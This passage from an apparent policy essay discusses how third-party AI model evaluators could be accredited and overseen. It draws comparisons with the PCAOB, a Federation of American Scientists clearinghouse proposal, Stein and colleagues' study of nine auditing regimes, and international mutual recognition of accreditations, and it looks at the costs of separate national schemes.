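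The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board doesn't need to please auditors, because they must register with it and a levy funds it. An AI version without those powers would be another voluntary association. Even with them, it would depend on whoever appointed its members, as the accounting board depends on the Securities and Exchange Commission. It would also need a statute, and Congress passed the one that created the accounting board only after Enron collapsed.

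The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would both accredit auditors and assign them to audits, so developers would no longer choose their own auditors. Developers would fund it through an opt-in fee. The paper argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and that neutral technical oversight by those agencies will suffer. A clearinghouse under direct government oversight could have the same problem, although writing its accreditation criteria into law would make interference easier to spot.

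Stein and colleagues' comparison of nine auditing regimes helps show which work should go to private auditors. The regimes were mostly American and included those for aircraft, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies did more of the auditing where information was sensitive, claims were costly to verify, risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, officials help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials assess only the auditors.

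Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in the most safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Under public oversight, private firms could review governance and security and run tests that only query the model from outside. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff to do its part. The nine cases show what governments do, but the researchers didn't measure whether it works, so the support for their advice is weaker than it sounds. Practice has also moved away from their proposal, since OpenAI has invited private evaluators such as Apollo and METR to work inside the company.

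The division between auditing and judging auditors suggests that an accreditation body or oversight board should run the list of evaluators, with a safety institute in a supporting role. The body or board would handle applications, hear complaints and make the decisions. The institute would build secret test models, lend specialists to the assessment teams and publish any disagreement with the final decision. This keeps most of the institute's technical advantage while removing its power to exclude a competitor. The institute would still have some influence, because it could design the examination to suit its own methods.

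### One approval in many countries

A host's approval is more useful if other governments accept it. Accreditation bodies have the best system for this. They inspect each other, and under the EU regulation, authorities in one member state must accept accreditations from another member state's body if that body has passed its inspection. UKAS lost this automatic acceptance when Britain left the EU, but it still takes part in wider international agreements. According to the International Accreditation Forum, UKAS also helped to form a consortium on AI quality, which the forum has joined. None of these arrangements can make up for the lack of an agreed standard for testing frontier models.

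Demand for outside evaluation is spreading faster than ways to recognise evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reported that nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations. Proposals in Kenya and Nigeria would have regulators themselves accredit AI auditors. Both countries are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers among the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues studied.

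A regulator has an advantage over an institute because it could refuse reports from unaccredited auditors. But neither country hosts a frontier developer. Their regulators could set conditions for selling or using a system locally, and might still be unable to get an auditor deep access to a model built in California. They would also need assessors with rare skills that richer governments struggle to hire.

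Separate national schemes would be expensive for evaluators. If an accreditation costs £30,000 a year and an evaluator needs one in each of twenty jurisdictions, it would pay £600,000 a year, more than twice the £250,000 in fixed costs assumed earlier. A small specialist would probably apply in two or three and leave the others to large consultancies. Kenya or Nigeria could instead accept a foreign proficiency test as evidence of technical skill and check only what the foreign accreditor couldn't, such as whether the evaluator can test a model in Swahili or Hausa.
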